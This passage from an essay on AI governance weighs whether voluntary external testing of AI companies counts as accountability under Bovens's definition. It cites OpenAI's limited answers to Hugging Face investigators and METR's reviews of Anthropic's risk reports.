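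The rest of the dispute is about what accountability means, and more evidence would not resolve it. Defenders of the voluntary system count a repaired flaw or an embarrassing report as success. Critics reply that nobody was obliged to act on any judgement. Bovens's definition supports the defenders on one point. It doesn't require the forum to have a veto, so a company that loses customers after a critical report has faced consequences.

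But the definition also requires the actor to give an explanation, and on this point the critics have the better argument. OpenAI answered the Hugging Face investigators' questions because it had agreed to, and it could rule out questions about its own response to the attack. A minister who chose which members of parliament could ask questions, and on which subjects, would not be accountable to parliament in any useful sense.

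The two sides also mean different things by judging a company. Outsiders have mostly judged models, and a company can reasonably say that it invited testers to do that. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to judging conduct, because METR examines whether Anthropic had good enough reasons for its conclusions.
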